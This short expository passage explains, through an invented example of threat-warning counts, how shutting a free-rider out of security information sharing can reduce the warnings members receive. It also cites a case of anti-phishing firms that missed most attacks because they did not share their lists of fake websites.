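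Excluding a free-rider can also harm members. In the invented year, suppose that ten of the 80 immediately published warnings came from the holdout's reports of attacks on its own systems. If the government shuts the holdout out of its briefings and the holdout stops reporting in return, members receive 90 warnings instead of 100. They still receive more warnings than the holdout, but are less safe than before.

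Bouwman and colleagues recall a similar case among companies that fight phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords. These companies once kept their lists of fake websites from one another. Each believed it was protecting its clients well, but together they missed most of the attacks they were hired to detect.
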